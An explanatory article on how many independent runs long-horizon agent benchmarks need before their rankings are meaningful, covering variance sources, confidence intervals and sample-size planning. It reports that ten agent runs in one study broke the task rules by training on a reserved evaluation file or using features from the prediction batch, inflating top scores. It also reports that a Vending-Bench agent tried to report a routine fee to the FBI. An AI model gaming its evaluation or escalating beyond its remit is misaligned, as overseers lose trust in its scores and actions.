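# How many runs a long-horizon agent benchmark needs before its rankings mean anything

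## What is a long-horizon agent benchmark, and what is one run of it?

A long-horizon agent benchmark is a test in which an AI model works on one task for hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step changes the situation the model faces in the next. The task may be running a simulated shop, managing a football club or completing an engineering project. The model acts as an agent, which means that a program calls it in a loop. On each call, the model picks an action, such as sending an email or setting a price, and the program returns the result. Each long attempt produces one score, whereas a conventional benchmark counts a model's right answers to many separate questions.

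Some long-horizon benchmarks set a defined goal that takes many steps to reach, such as a long series of operations on websites. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a benchmark on vending operations, distinguishes these from tests of sustained operation, which run for a fixed span of simulated calendar time. In those tests, costs accrue whether or not the agent does anything, and the score is the economic result accumulated by the end date.

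### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, puts an agent in charge of a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent starts with $500 in the bank and has one year to make money. The location costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt, which ends its attempt. To earn anything, the agent has to search the web for wholesalers, agree a price by email, wait for the goods to reach a storage room, move them into the machine and set prices. Sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season and the weather. Card payments reach the account within a day, but coins and notes stay in the machine until the agent collects them.

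Suppliers may cheat by quoting unreasonable prices or by offering one deal and delivering another, and even honest suppliers bargain. Deliveries run late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

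A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder, Petersson (2026), said the benchmark takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for other well-known agent tests, though he added that he had not surveyed every benchmark.

The score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the program that supplies the model's context (the text it sees at each turn), tools and memory. The first version of the benchmark, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), had a simple harness in which the model saw the latest 30,000 tokens, or word fragments, of its own history and could store older facts in a scratchpad and two databases. When Backlund and Petersson varied how much history one small model saw, the agents that saw more did worse. This is weak evidence because each setting had only five attempts, but it is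 enough reason to name the harness alongside the model.

A run is one complete attempt, from the starting $500 to the end of the year or bankruptcy. Much of what happens during a run is random, such as how many customers turn up. Simulators usually draw such events from a random-number generator, and the generator's starting number, called the world seed, determines the sequence it produces. *AhaBench* (2026), whose vending simulator is inspired by Vending-Bench, tests each model on five seeds in its main evaluation.

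Runs of the same model with the same seed can still differ. In both versions of Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' emails, which introduces chance into the runs, as *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out for the original. The agent is also a source of randomness because a language model normally samples each word from a probability distribution, so its runs can differ even in a fully deterministic environment.

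Andon Labs publishes its results as a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models, here by their average final balance over five runs. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that in mid-November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had averaged $16,484, GPT-6 Astra $15,515, and Claude Fable 5.2, in twelfth place, $9,628. Cost is a likely reason for using only five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reports six runs for each new model, puts the fees for one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so fifty runs of Astra would cost about $40,000.

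### How runs went wrong in 2025

The first Vending-Bench was simpler. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, with no fixed number of days, and the score was net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean score, $2,218, and o3-mini came second with $907. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, below the starting balance, and every model had runs that derailed.

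The trouble usually began when the agent sent its helper program to restock the machine on the morning a supplier had given as the expected arrival date. The goods had not yet arrived, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again later. In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed and then, when the $2 fee kept leaving the account, tried to report the charge to the FBI. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began typing its tool commands as ordinary text and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation stopped.

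Averages hid much of this variation between runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold 89 items per run on average, but four of its five runs failed within days without a sale, so the remaining run must have sold about 445.

These models were from early 2025. Andon Labs now finds that the best performers keep using tools at a steady rate through the whole year. Total collapse has become less of a concern among the top-ranked models, but a small early accident can still change the final balance a lot.

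### Path dependence

The reason is path dependence, meaning that early events change which later states and choices are available. The effect can be strong. For example, agents A and B both start with $500 and follow the same policy: every ten days, they spend half their cash on stock, sell all of it for twice what it cost, and pay $20 in fees. Each round therefore multiplies the cash by 1.5 and subtracts $20. The only difference is that B's first delivery never arrives and the supplier keeps the money.

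| Day | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| 10 | $730 | $230 | $500 |
| 20 | $1,075 | $325 | $750 |
| 30 | $1,593 | $468 | $1,125 |
| 40 | $2,369 | $681 | $1,688 |

B lost goods that had cost $250. By day 40 it is $1,688 behind, because it has less money to reinvest and the gap grows by half every ten days. Someone who saw only the last row might think A was more than three times as good a manager as B, although the two are identical.

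Growth like this cannot last a year, because a vending machine holds limited stock and a street corner has a limited number of customers. Once both agents sell as much as the site allows, they earn the same amount each day, so the gap stops widening but does not close. B runs about 32 days behind A, so it ends the year short by whatever A earned in the final 32 days. The effect of the lost parcel also depends on the agents' policy. If both had spent their whole $500 on the first order, the same loss would have bankrupted B within two weeks.

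Earlier events also affect an agent through the records it reads. In *AhaBench*, each decision is a new request to the model, and the model learns about earlier events only from a few recent summaries and the state of the business. In the original Vending-Bench, the model reads its own recent transcript, so it uses an email declaring the business dead as evidence the next day. The transcript can still mislead the model after cash has recovered.

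### One run is one draw

Researchers have studied such worlds for decades using discrete-event simulations, which are models whose state changes only when an event occurs, such as an order, a delivery or a sale. The clock jumps from one event to the next. Engineers use these models to study bank queues, factories and supply chains. Vending-Bench has much the same structure, except that a language model makes the decisions instead of a programmed rule.

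*Output Analysis for Simulations* (Nakayama, 2006) opens with a story about an analyst who spends many hours building a simulation, runs it once, and shows the boss a good result. The boss approves the design, but the real system performs badly. The single run showed only one of the many outcomes that the same design could have produced.

*Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas* (Law, 2023) shows how much runs can vary, using a simulated motor-vehicle office with five clerks and one queue. Each run simulates one day, and only the random numbers differ between runs. The average waits in the first five runs were 10.37, 2.17, 8.03, 7.93 and 1.83 minutes. An analyst who stopped after one run could have reported an average wait of about ten minutes or about two.

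This is why users of simulation treat the output of a run as a single draw from a distribution of possible outputs. A longer run is still one draw, because the observations inside it are not independent. As Law explains, one customer's long wait tends to mean a long wait for the next. Similarly, a vending agent's balance on day 200 is mostly its balance on day 199, and 365 daily balances still give only one final result. Getting another draw requires an independent replication, which is a new run with the same settings, fresh randomness and nothing carried over from earlier runs. For an agent, this includes starting with an empty memory, because notes from an earlier run would make the two results dependent.

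A real business cannot be run again from the same starting point, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". When Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT as the manager of a café in Stockholm, Gemini had run the café during the publicity around its opening, and GPT took over under different conditions. Their profits are therefore weak evidence of which model manages better. A simulator can restart from the same first morning as often as the budget allows.

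### From five balances to a confidence interval

Suppose a model finishes five runs with balances of $4,000, $7,000, $8,000, $9,000 and $12,000. The mean, their sum divided by five, is $8,000.

The standard deviation is the spread of single runs around their mean. Subtract the mean from each balance, square the differences and add them up, which gives 34 million. Divide by one less than the number of runs, which gives 8.5 million, and take the square root: $2,915. (The divisor is four because the mean comes from the same five numbers and so lies a little closer to them than the true mean would.)

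The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent runs. Here that is $2,915 / √5, or $1,304. More runs shrink the standard error, and halving it takes four times as many. The standard deviation stays roughly the same, because more runs do not make the model more consistent. A plus-or-minus figure beside a score could be either quantity, and at five runs the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.

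A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range for the true mean, the average that endless runs would approach:

mean ± t × (standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of runs and t is a multiplier from a standard table. For a 95% interval, t is 2.776 with five runs and falls towards 1.96 as more runs give a better estimate of the spread. The interval in the example is $8,000 ± $3,620, or $4,380 to $11,620. The 95% is the success rate of the procedure, so if a thousand teams each made five runs and computed an interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true mean. The interval estimates the mean, not the result of the next run, and two of the five balances above lie outside it.

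Even the 95% is approximate unless the balances follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Nakayama recommends at least 50 runs for a simpler version of the formula, and warns that with very lopsided outputs, a nominal 90% interval may contain the true value only 75% of the time. A model that usually does well but occasionally collapses has a lopsided distribution. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five runs include no collapse, and the computed interval will then be misleadingly narrow.

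### Three meanings of "better"

We can rank models in at least three ways: by their average, by how dependable they are, or by which would win if each ran once. These rankings may differ. In the invented results below, model P is the one from the previous example.

| Model | Five final balances | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of winning a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $4,000, $7,000, $8,000, $9,000, $12,000 | $8,000 | $2,915 | 48% |
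| Q | $7,200, $7,400, $7,500, $7,600, $7,800 | $7,500 | $224 | 32% |
| R | $3,000, $3,500, $4,500, $5,000, $28,000 | $8,800 | $10,762 | 20% |

The last column shows each model's chance of having the highest balance when one balance is drawn at random for each model. R has the best average, Q is the most dependable, and P is the most likely to win a single draw. R's lead depends on one run; without it, R's mean would be $4,000.

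Which question matters depends on the use. Someone who pools the takings from hundreds of machines should care about the average, while an owner with one machine and no savings may well prefer Q. Sorting a leaderboard by the mean is a way to answer the first question, but readers can easily take the order as an answer to the other two.

The 2025 results show the same disagreement. Sonnet's average was more than double o3-mini's, but o3-mini increased its net worth in four runs out of five and Sonnet in only three. The two measures of dependability also disagree, since Sonnet's worst run ($476) still beat o3-mini's worst ($369). If one run of each model were compared, o3-mini would win at least 8 of the 25 possible pairings, because each of its four profitable runs finished ahead of both of Sonnet's unprofitable ones.

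## How much do identical runs differ, and how often does the order change?

Five runs each of Sonnet and o3-mini are too few to show how often such a comparison gives the wrong winner. Several research groups have since measured this by running agents many times with the model, harness and task fixed, and recording how far the scores spread. The order usually held when systems' scores were far apart but often changed when they were close, as the top two on a leaderboard may well be.

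### Where the differences come from

Runs differ partly because the model samples tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Runs differ even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and should in theory produce the same run every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature, and found that scores varied at least as much at 0.

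One reason identical runs differ is that computers round the result of every addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks.

The company hosting a model can also change the software behind it without changing the model's name. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of every harness they tested, but they could not fix the builds, server load or routing behind their hosted models. The variation they measured therefore includes the effects of any changes in these. They checked one batch of runs for drift and found none, as the first and second halves had the same average score to four decimals.

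Providers also decide which requests to refuse. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to speed up 32 scientific programs. A safety filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of them because it flagged the sessions as cybersecurity or biology. The model scores 59.4% if those three count as failures and 65.6% on the other 29.

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic measured this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), the company kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same across six resource settings, from a strict cap with no room for brief spikes to no limit. Under the strict cap, 5.8% of attempts hit infrastructure errors. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous settings, a gap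 that *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* notes is larger than the margin between top places on some leaderboards.

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they do not remove this kind of error. If one laboratory tests its model on machines with more resources than another's, a hundred runs each will only give a more precise measurement of the unfair gap. The remedy is to give every model the same resources, and enough of them. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with plenty of spare capacity, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

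Machines can also add random noise after the agent has finished. Liu and colleagues took completed programs from two agents and scored each one twice more without calling the model again. The overall score still varied, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Most programs ran at a steady speed, but 10 of the 173 passed the correctness checks one time and failed the other, usually because their numerical error was near the permitted limit.

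Finally, chance enters through the simulated world, including any language model that plays a supplier or a customer. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests programming assistants by having a model play the programmer asking for help, either as a relaxed user or as a mildly rude one. The paper reports little variation between repeated evaluations, but each covers 32 conversations, which already averages out much of the variation between individual conversations.

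### How one word changes the outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues repeatedly ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each combination on the full set ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The score for each pass through the set is the percentage of problems fixed.

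The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 points apart for the steadiest combination and 6.0 points apart for the least steady. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. If scores are roughly normal, two passes by the same agent would differ by three points or more about 16% of the time, and developers have announced improvements of that size after a single pass.

The attempts diverge almost immediately. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point at which two attempts first differed was the fifth token at the model's usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, which is still within the first 1% of the attempt.

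In one example at temperature 0, two attempts to repair a function in Django, a web framework, began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file, put its correction in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem. Once the texts differ, the model computes its next probabilities from different histories, and the command it chooses brings back different information, so a word that is no better in itself can still lead to a different result.

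An agent's success on any one problem can depend on luck. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would have mixed results on more than a third of the problems.

### Ten runs each in one market

In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured how much identical runs of a simulated business differ. An agent starts with $80,000 and runs a cross-border wholesale shop for 30 simulated days. It chooses products and suppliers, applies for permits, sets prices and answers buyers, while 60 scripted competitors follow fixed rules. The score is the shop's net worth at the end, with unsold stock valued at 85% of its cost.

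Each of 15 models had ten runs at its highest effort setting. All 150 runs used the same world seed, so they began in the same market.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean | Runs ending at $80,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | $140,816 to $236,160 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | $135,113 to $202,620 | 10 |
| Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | $139,781 to $188,627 | 10 |
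| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | $28,321 | $105,692 to $146,212 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | $104,021 to $130,941 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | $81,773 to $142,784 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | $67,672 to $120,220 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | $31,759 | $70,347 to $115,785 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | $52,958 to $125,887 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | $30,921 | $33,623 to $77,862 | 1 |
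| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | $27,568 | $32,812 to $72,254 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | $31,145 | $25,676 to $70,236 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | $35,218 | $17,871 to $68,258 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $46,130 | $7,805 to $73,803 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | $900 to $40,813 | 0 |

The highest mean is nine times the lowest, so the models clearly differ, but runs of the same model differ a lot too. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest mean and the largest standard deviation, and it lost money in one run, while the next four models never lost money. GPT-5.5 was by far the steadiest, with a standard deviation of $18,816. DeepSeek V4 Pro's standard deviation is larger than its mean.

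Pan and colleagues summarise this with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between models and not from run-to-run variation. For scores that average k runs, it is:

ICC = B / (B + W/k)

B is the variance between the models' true means, and W is the variance among runs of the same model. Averaging k runs reduces the run-to-run variance to W/k but doesn't change B. The published table implies a typical run-to-run standard deviation of about $38,800 and a standard deviation between models of about $50,300. Squaring these, in thousands of dollars, gives a W of about 1,506 and a B of about 2,525.

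| Runs averaged | Calculation | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,525 / (2,525 + 1,506) | 0.626 |
| 5 | 2,525 / (2,525 + 301) | 0.893 |
| 10 | 2,525 / (2,525 + 151) | 0.944 |

With one run per model, more than a third of the variance in the scores is luck. With ten, it is under 6%.

They also tested the ranking directly with split-half reliability. They randomly divided each model's ten runs into two groups of five, ranked the 15 models with each group, and compared the two rankings, repeating this 50,000 times. The average rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is very close to the value expected from the ICC, about 0.893 for two independent five-run averages. The same three models filled the top three places in both halves 98.7% of the time.

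The 50,000 divisions all reshuffle the same 150 runs, so they are not independent evidence. Every run also used the same world seed, so the result shows that the ranking is fairly repeatable in that market but does not show whether it would be in others.

### Why first place is still open

The order at the top of the leaderboard is unsettled despite the ICC of 0.944, which describes the whole field. Most of the variance between models comes from the gap between those that more than double their money and those that lose most of it. Adding a very weak model would raise the ICC further without providing any new information about the leaders.

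Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean is $19,621 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The standard error of that gap is √((66,641² + 47,185²) / 10), or about $25,800. A 95% interval for the true gap extends from about $35,000 in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour to about $74,000 in Gemini's. If the true means equalled those in the table and results were normally distributed, GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank higher in about 41% of single-run comparisons and 30% of comparisons between five-run averages.

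For the top three models alone, the ICC calculation gives an estimate of B below zero, because their means differ by less than run-to-run luck would typically produce with ten runs each. These 30 runs therefore give no evidence that the three models differ, though they may differ by too little for ten runs each to detect.

Membership of the top three was stable because third place is about $38,000 ahead of fourth, a wide gap compared with the uncertainty in five-run averages. That stability is little evidence of the order within the top three.

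Pan and colleagues also recorded how often the same model led both halves, but the paper doesn't report the figure. A rough estimate from the means and standard deviations, again assuming normally distributed results, is that two sets of five runs would have the same leader slightly less than half the time. It would be defensible to list the first three models in this table as tied.

The order of Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max, in seventh to ninth place, also means very little. They are within $4,600 of one another, and each has a standard deviation above $31,000.

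### Fifty-two runs on one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in more depth. An agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and can run 40 experiments to improve the program. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the starting program scores 0.7148. The test uses a million flights that no agent sees.

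The 584 runs came from three studies. A broad study ran six harnesses with six hosted models, three times for each pairing. The main study ran three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models, 52 times for each pairing. The last study ran the same three harnesses 52 times each with a larger model.

In the main study, the average scores of the six pairings of harness and model ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation among runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, so the choice of pairing affected the score less than the variation between identical runs did. Scoring did not cause this variation, since retraining a finished program changed its score by at most about 0.0002 in the cases checked.

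They then checked how often a small comparison would pick the wrong winner. For two pairings with the same model, they took every possible set of three runs from each and compared the averages. The weaker pairing won 28 to 44% of the time, depending on which two pairings they compared.

These differences were small, and telling such close pairings apart would take tens of runs or more. But single runs can put two models in the wrong order even when their averages clearly differ. GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, a difference of more than seven standard errors, so there is little doubt that the larger model did better. If each model were run once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time.

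Part of the spread may come from how much compute each run used. Within a pairing, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. That doesn't prove that making an agent use more compute would help, because an agent whose search is going well may simply continue for longer. A lucky run's advantage also carried over only partly to new data. When the researchers tested the programs on flights from a later year, the old and new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38 within a pairing.

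Cheating also explains some of the highest scores. Ten of the 312 runs in the main study broke the task's rules. Five trained their program on a labelled file that the rules reserved for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were predicting. None of the ten saw the hidden test, but they included the seven highest scores in the study. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

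Removing the ten runs that broke the rules barely changes the spread between the pairings' averages, but it changes which agent has the best average. With every run included, Hermes comes first with both models. Among the runs that followed the rules, OpenCode comes first with GLM-5.3 Flash and pi comes first with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Eight of the ten rule-breaking runs were Hermes runs. This is a reason to check what the winning runs did when ranking by the best run or by the average of a few.

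### An order that held

*Accelerate Bench* gives the opposite impression. An agent has up to eight hours to speed up each of 32 programs, and its reward is the fraction of running time it saves, or zero if the new program is incorrect. In the first version of the benchmark, eight agents attempted every task three times. Liu and colleagues treated these attempts as three complete rounds and compared the rankings from each round.

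The order hardly changed. The same agents finished first, second and last in every round. The only changes were between the agents in third and fourth place and among those in fifth to seventh. Between any two rounds, at most three of the 28 pairs of agents swapped order.

This stability has two causes. First, the agents' average scores were far apart, ranging from 11.8% to 35.8%, and the agents that swapped places mostly had similar averages. Second, averaging over 32 tasks reduced the variation between rounds. An agent's reward on a single task had an average standard deviation of 6.9 to 13.2 points between rounds, depending on the agent, compared with only 0.6 to 3.9 points for its overall score.

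When luck on each task is independent, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the standard deviation of an average over n similar tasks is the single-task standard deviation divided by √n. For 32 tasks, a single-task standard deviation of 6.9 to 13.2 points gives a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.3 points for the average. The observed standard deviations are scattered around that range, as expected when each comes from only three rounds.

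SWE-bench Verified benefits even more from averaging because it has 500 problems. A standard deviation of 1.5 points for the average score implies about 1.5 × √500, or 34 points, for a typical single problem, so individual results are very unpredictable.

The many days of a long business simulation steady its score less than independent days would, because one chance event can affect every day after it. The more strongly the days are correlated, the less they steady the score.

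Suppose that a score is the average of n daily profits, that the luck on each day has standard deviation s, and that any two days' luck has correlation r. The standard deviation of the score is then:

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

With 30 independent days, r is 0 and the result is 0.18s. If r is 0.5, the result is 0.72s, about the same as with two independent days. More days would hardly help, since the result cannot fall below 0.71s. Real correlations usually fade as days get further apart, so this example is too pessimistic for a very long run. But it shows why 30 days in one shop give much less information than 30 short tasks that each start afresh.

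Averaging over tasks doesn't cancel luck that affects every task at once, such as a provider changing its model midweek, and it doesn't separate agents whose scores are close. For the second version of the benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents once on each task and repeated the whole evaluation for two of them. The standard deviations between repeats were 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. The agents in third to sixth place in the main table scored 49.2, 47.2, 45.2 and 45.0%, so another round could easily reorder them. Liu and colleagues warn that one run cannot order agents a few points apart.

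### How far can a single task swing?

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to answer this for office work. It tests agents on 106 tasks in real business software, such as approving an expense claim in one program and entering the bill and payment in another. Most tasks take more than 100 steps. The main score is the weighted share of checkpoints the agent passes.

For four models, the researchers compared one attempt at each task with the best of three, which raised the average score by about 8 points. They do not report how much scores varied between attempts at the same task, but the gain allows an estimate. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 8 points therefore suggests a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points on a typical task, which is in the range that Liu and colleagues measured on their own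 tasks.

On some tasks, scores could differ much more between runs, because later checkpoints depend on earlier ones. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to add a company called Arcturus Digital to an accounting program as a customer. It also entered the name of the company's contact person, and the program created a personal customer under that name. The agent failed the customer checkpoint, worth 1 point of 33. It then attached the invoices and the payment to the wrong customer, so it failed four more checkpoints worth 9 points in total. A run that avoided this mistake could have scored up to 30 percentage points higher.

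A 30-point swing on such a task moves the final score by less than 0.3 points if the benchmark has 106 tasks, but by the full 30 points if it is the only task.

### Does variation grow with task length?

Bjarnason and colleagues share the common assumption that identical runs differ more on longer tasks, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones and leave the question to future work. There is a good argument for their view. Runs separate early, and each difference can lead to others, so differences have more time to build up in a longer run.

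*SaaS-Bench* shows that long tasks are harder, but not that their results vary more between runs. Average scores fall from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on those with the longest attempts, and agents pass fewer of the late checkpoints than of the early ones. Results can even vary less as tasks get harder. If an agent completes a task with probability p, the standard deviation of its pass-or-fail result is √(p × (1 − p)). That is 50 percentage points when p is 50%, 19 points when p is 3.8% (the best rate of full completion on *SaaS-Bench*), and zero when a task is so long that every run fails.

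Comparing different benchmarks also doesn't show whether longer tasks make results vary more between runs, because the benchmarks differ in more than length. The typical run-to-run standard deviation in *Business Arena* is about 41% of the average score, far more than for a full pass through SWE-bench Verified. But a *Business Arena* score is in dollars and comes from a single business, while a SWE-bench Verified score is the percentage of 500 problems solved.

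A longer run separates two agents better only if the expected gap between them grows faster than the standard deviation of that gap. Suppose one agent earns $10 a day more than another on average, so its expected lead is $1,000 after 100 days and $4,000 after 400. If each day's luck is independent, the standard deviation only doubles between day 100 and day 400, and the longer run separates the agents better. But if most of the luck comes from the choice of a supplier in the first week, and that choice keeps helping or hurting every day, the standard deviation also grows fourfold, and the longer run costs more without separating the agents any better.

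Researchers could use existing runs to test which of these describes agent benchmarks. A benchmark that records each agent's net worth every day already has the necessary data. For each day, they would divide the gap in net worth between two models by the standard deviation among their repeated runs, then check whether the ratio rises over time.

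## How many independent runs does it take to separate two models?

The number of runs depends on the size of the gap between two models relative to the spread among each model's runs. If the true gaps in *Business Arena* equal the published ones, about 13 runs per model would usually separate second place from fourth, but separating first from second would take about 136. Both figures come from the method of independent replications, which simulation researchers use to compare two systems with random outcomes.

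### From two sets of runs to one interval

The researchers first decide how to score every run, including awkward ones, before anyone sees a result. A bankruptcy has to count. They may repeat a run that a server failure cut short, but only under a rule they wrote down beforehand, because it is tempting to find a technical excuse to repeat a disappointing run. They also fix the model version, harness, effort setting and starting state.

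The second step is to run each model n times with fresh randomness. The third is to calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the two means:

gap ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of runs, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and the square root is the standard error of the gap. The multiplier t comes from the usual table, which requires a number called the degrees of freedom. With a = s₁²/n₁ and b = s₂²/n₂, that number is:

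(a + b)² / (a²/(n₁ − 1) + b²/(n₂ − 1))

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test for comparing learning algorithms because it doesn't assume that both algorithms' results have the same standard deviation. That matters for agents too, since the largest standard deviation in *Business Arena* is 3.5 times the smallest.

For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, in second place there, averaged $42,915 more than Gemini 3.5 Flash in fourth. With ten runs each, the standard error of the gap is √((47,185² + 28,321²) / 10), or $17,403. With 14.7 degrees of freedom, the critical t value is 2.135, which gives a 95% interval of about $5,800 to $80,100. The interval excludes zero, which is evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better in this market, but the size of its lead remains very uncertain.

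The intervals that Pan and colleagues publish for each of these two models overlap from $135,113 to $146,212, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the models don't differ. The standard error of the gap between two models is smaller than the sum of their separate standard errors, so their intervals can overlap slightly even when the interval for the gap excludes zero.

An interval that includes zero, such as the one for first and second place, means only that there are too few runs to detect the difference between the models. The simulation textbook chapter *Comparing System Configurations* points out that two different systems will almost always differ somewhat, so such an interval doesn't show that the models are equal.

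### What makes runs independent

The standard error formula is valid only if the runs are independent, so nothing an agent saves, including notes, programs and databases, can carry over from one run to the next. Pan and colleagues therefore started every run in a fresh, isolated sandbox.

A response cache can cause the same problem. It stores the model's earlier answers and returns them when the same request arrives, so runs that begin with the same prompt would share their first decisions. A prompt cache doesn't cause this problem, because it only saves the provider from processing the same input text again, and the model still samples a new answer.

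Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* that runs with different random seeds may still be dependent if they share a cache, the state of the provider's servers or randomness in the grading. They add that nobody can check this from the finished table of scores, so the evidence has to come from how the researchers collected the runs.

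Timing matters for the same reason. If model A has all its runs on Monday and model B on Thursday, a change at the provider on Wednesday will look like a difference between the models. Alternating runs of the two models spreads such changes over both. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka similarly balanced hardware in their main study by running every pairing of harness and model on every machine.

Even weak dependence between runs greatly reduces the information they provide, as it does between the days of one run. If every pair of a model's runs has a correlation of 0.1, ten runs give as much information about its mean as 5.3 independent runs, and 136 runs give only as much as 9.4.

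Because the *Business Arena* runs shared one world seed, the calculations in this section apply only to that market.

### The planning formula

Before starting any runs, a researcher can estimate how many are needed. Let Δ be the true gap between the two models' mean scores, σ₁ and σ₂ the true standard deviations of their scores across runs, and n the number of runs per model. The standard error of the observed gap is √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n).

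At the usual 5% significance level, the test finds a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equal models would show a gap that large in 5% of experiments. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall below this threshold half the time. For the observed gap to exceed the threshold in 80% of experiments, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, because a normally distributed value exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time. This 80% is the power of the test, the chance that it detects a true gap of that size.

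The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n) and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

The first factor is about 7.85, but it depends on the chosen error rates. Raising the power to 90%, for example, replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires a third more runs. The table uses the published means and standard deviations from *Business Arena* as the true values.

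| Comparison | Gap | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) and MiniMax M2.5 (15th) | $167,632 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2nd) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (4th) | $42,915 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2nd) | $19,621 | 136 |
| Opus 4.8 (7th) and Opus 4.6 (8th) | $880 | about 23,900 |

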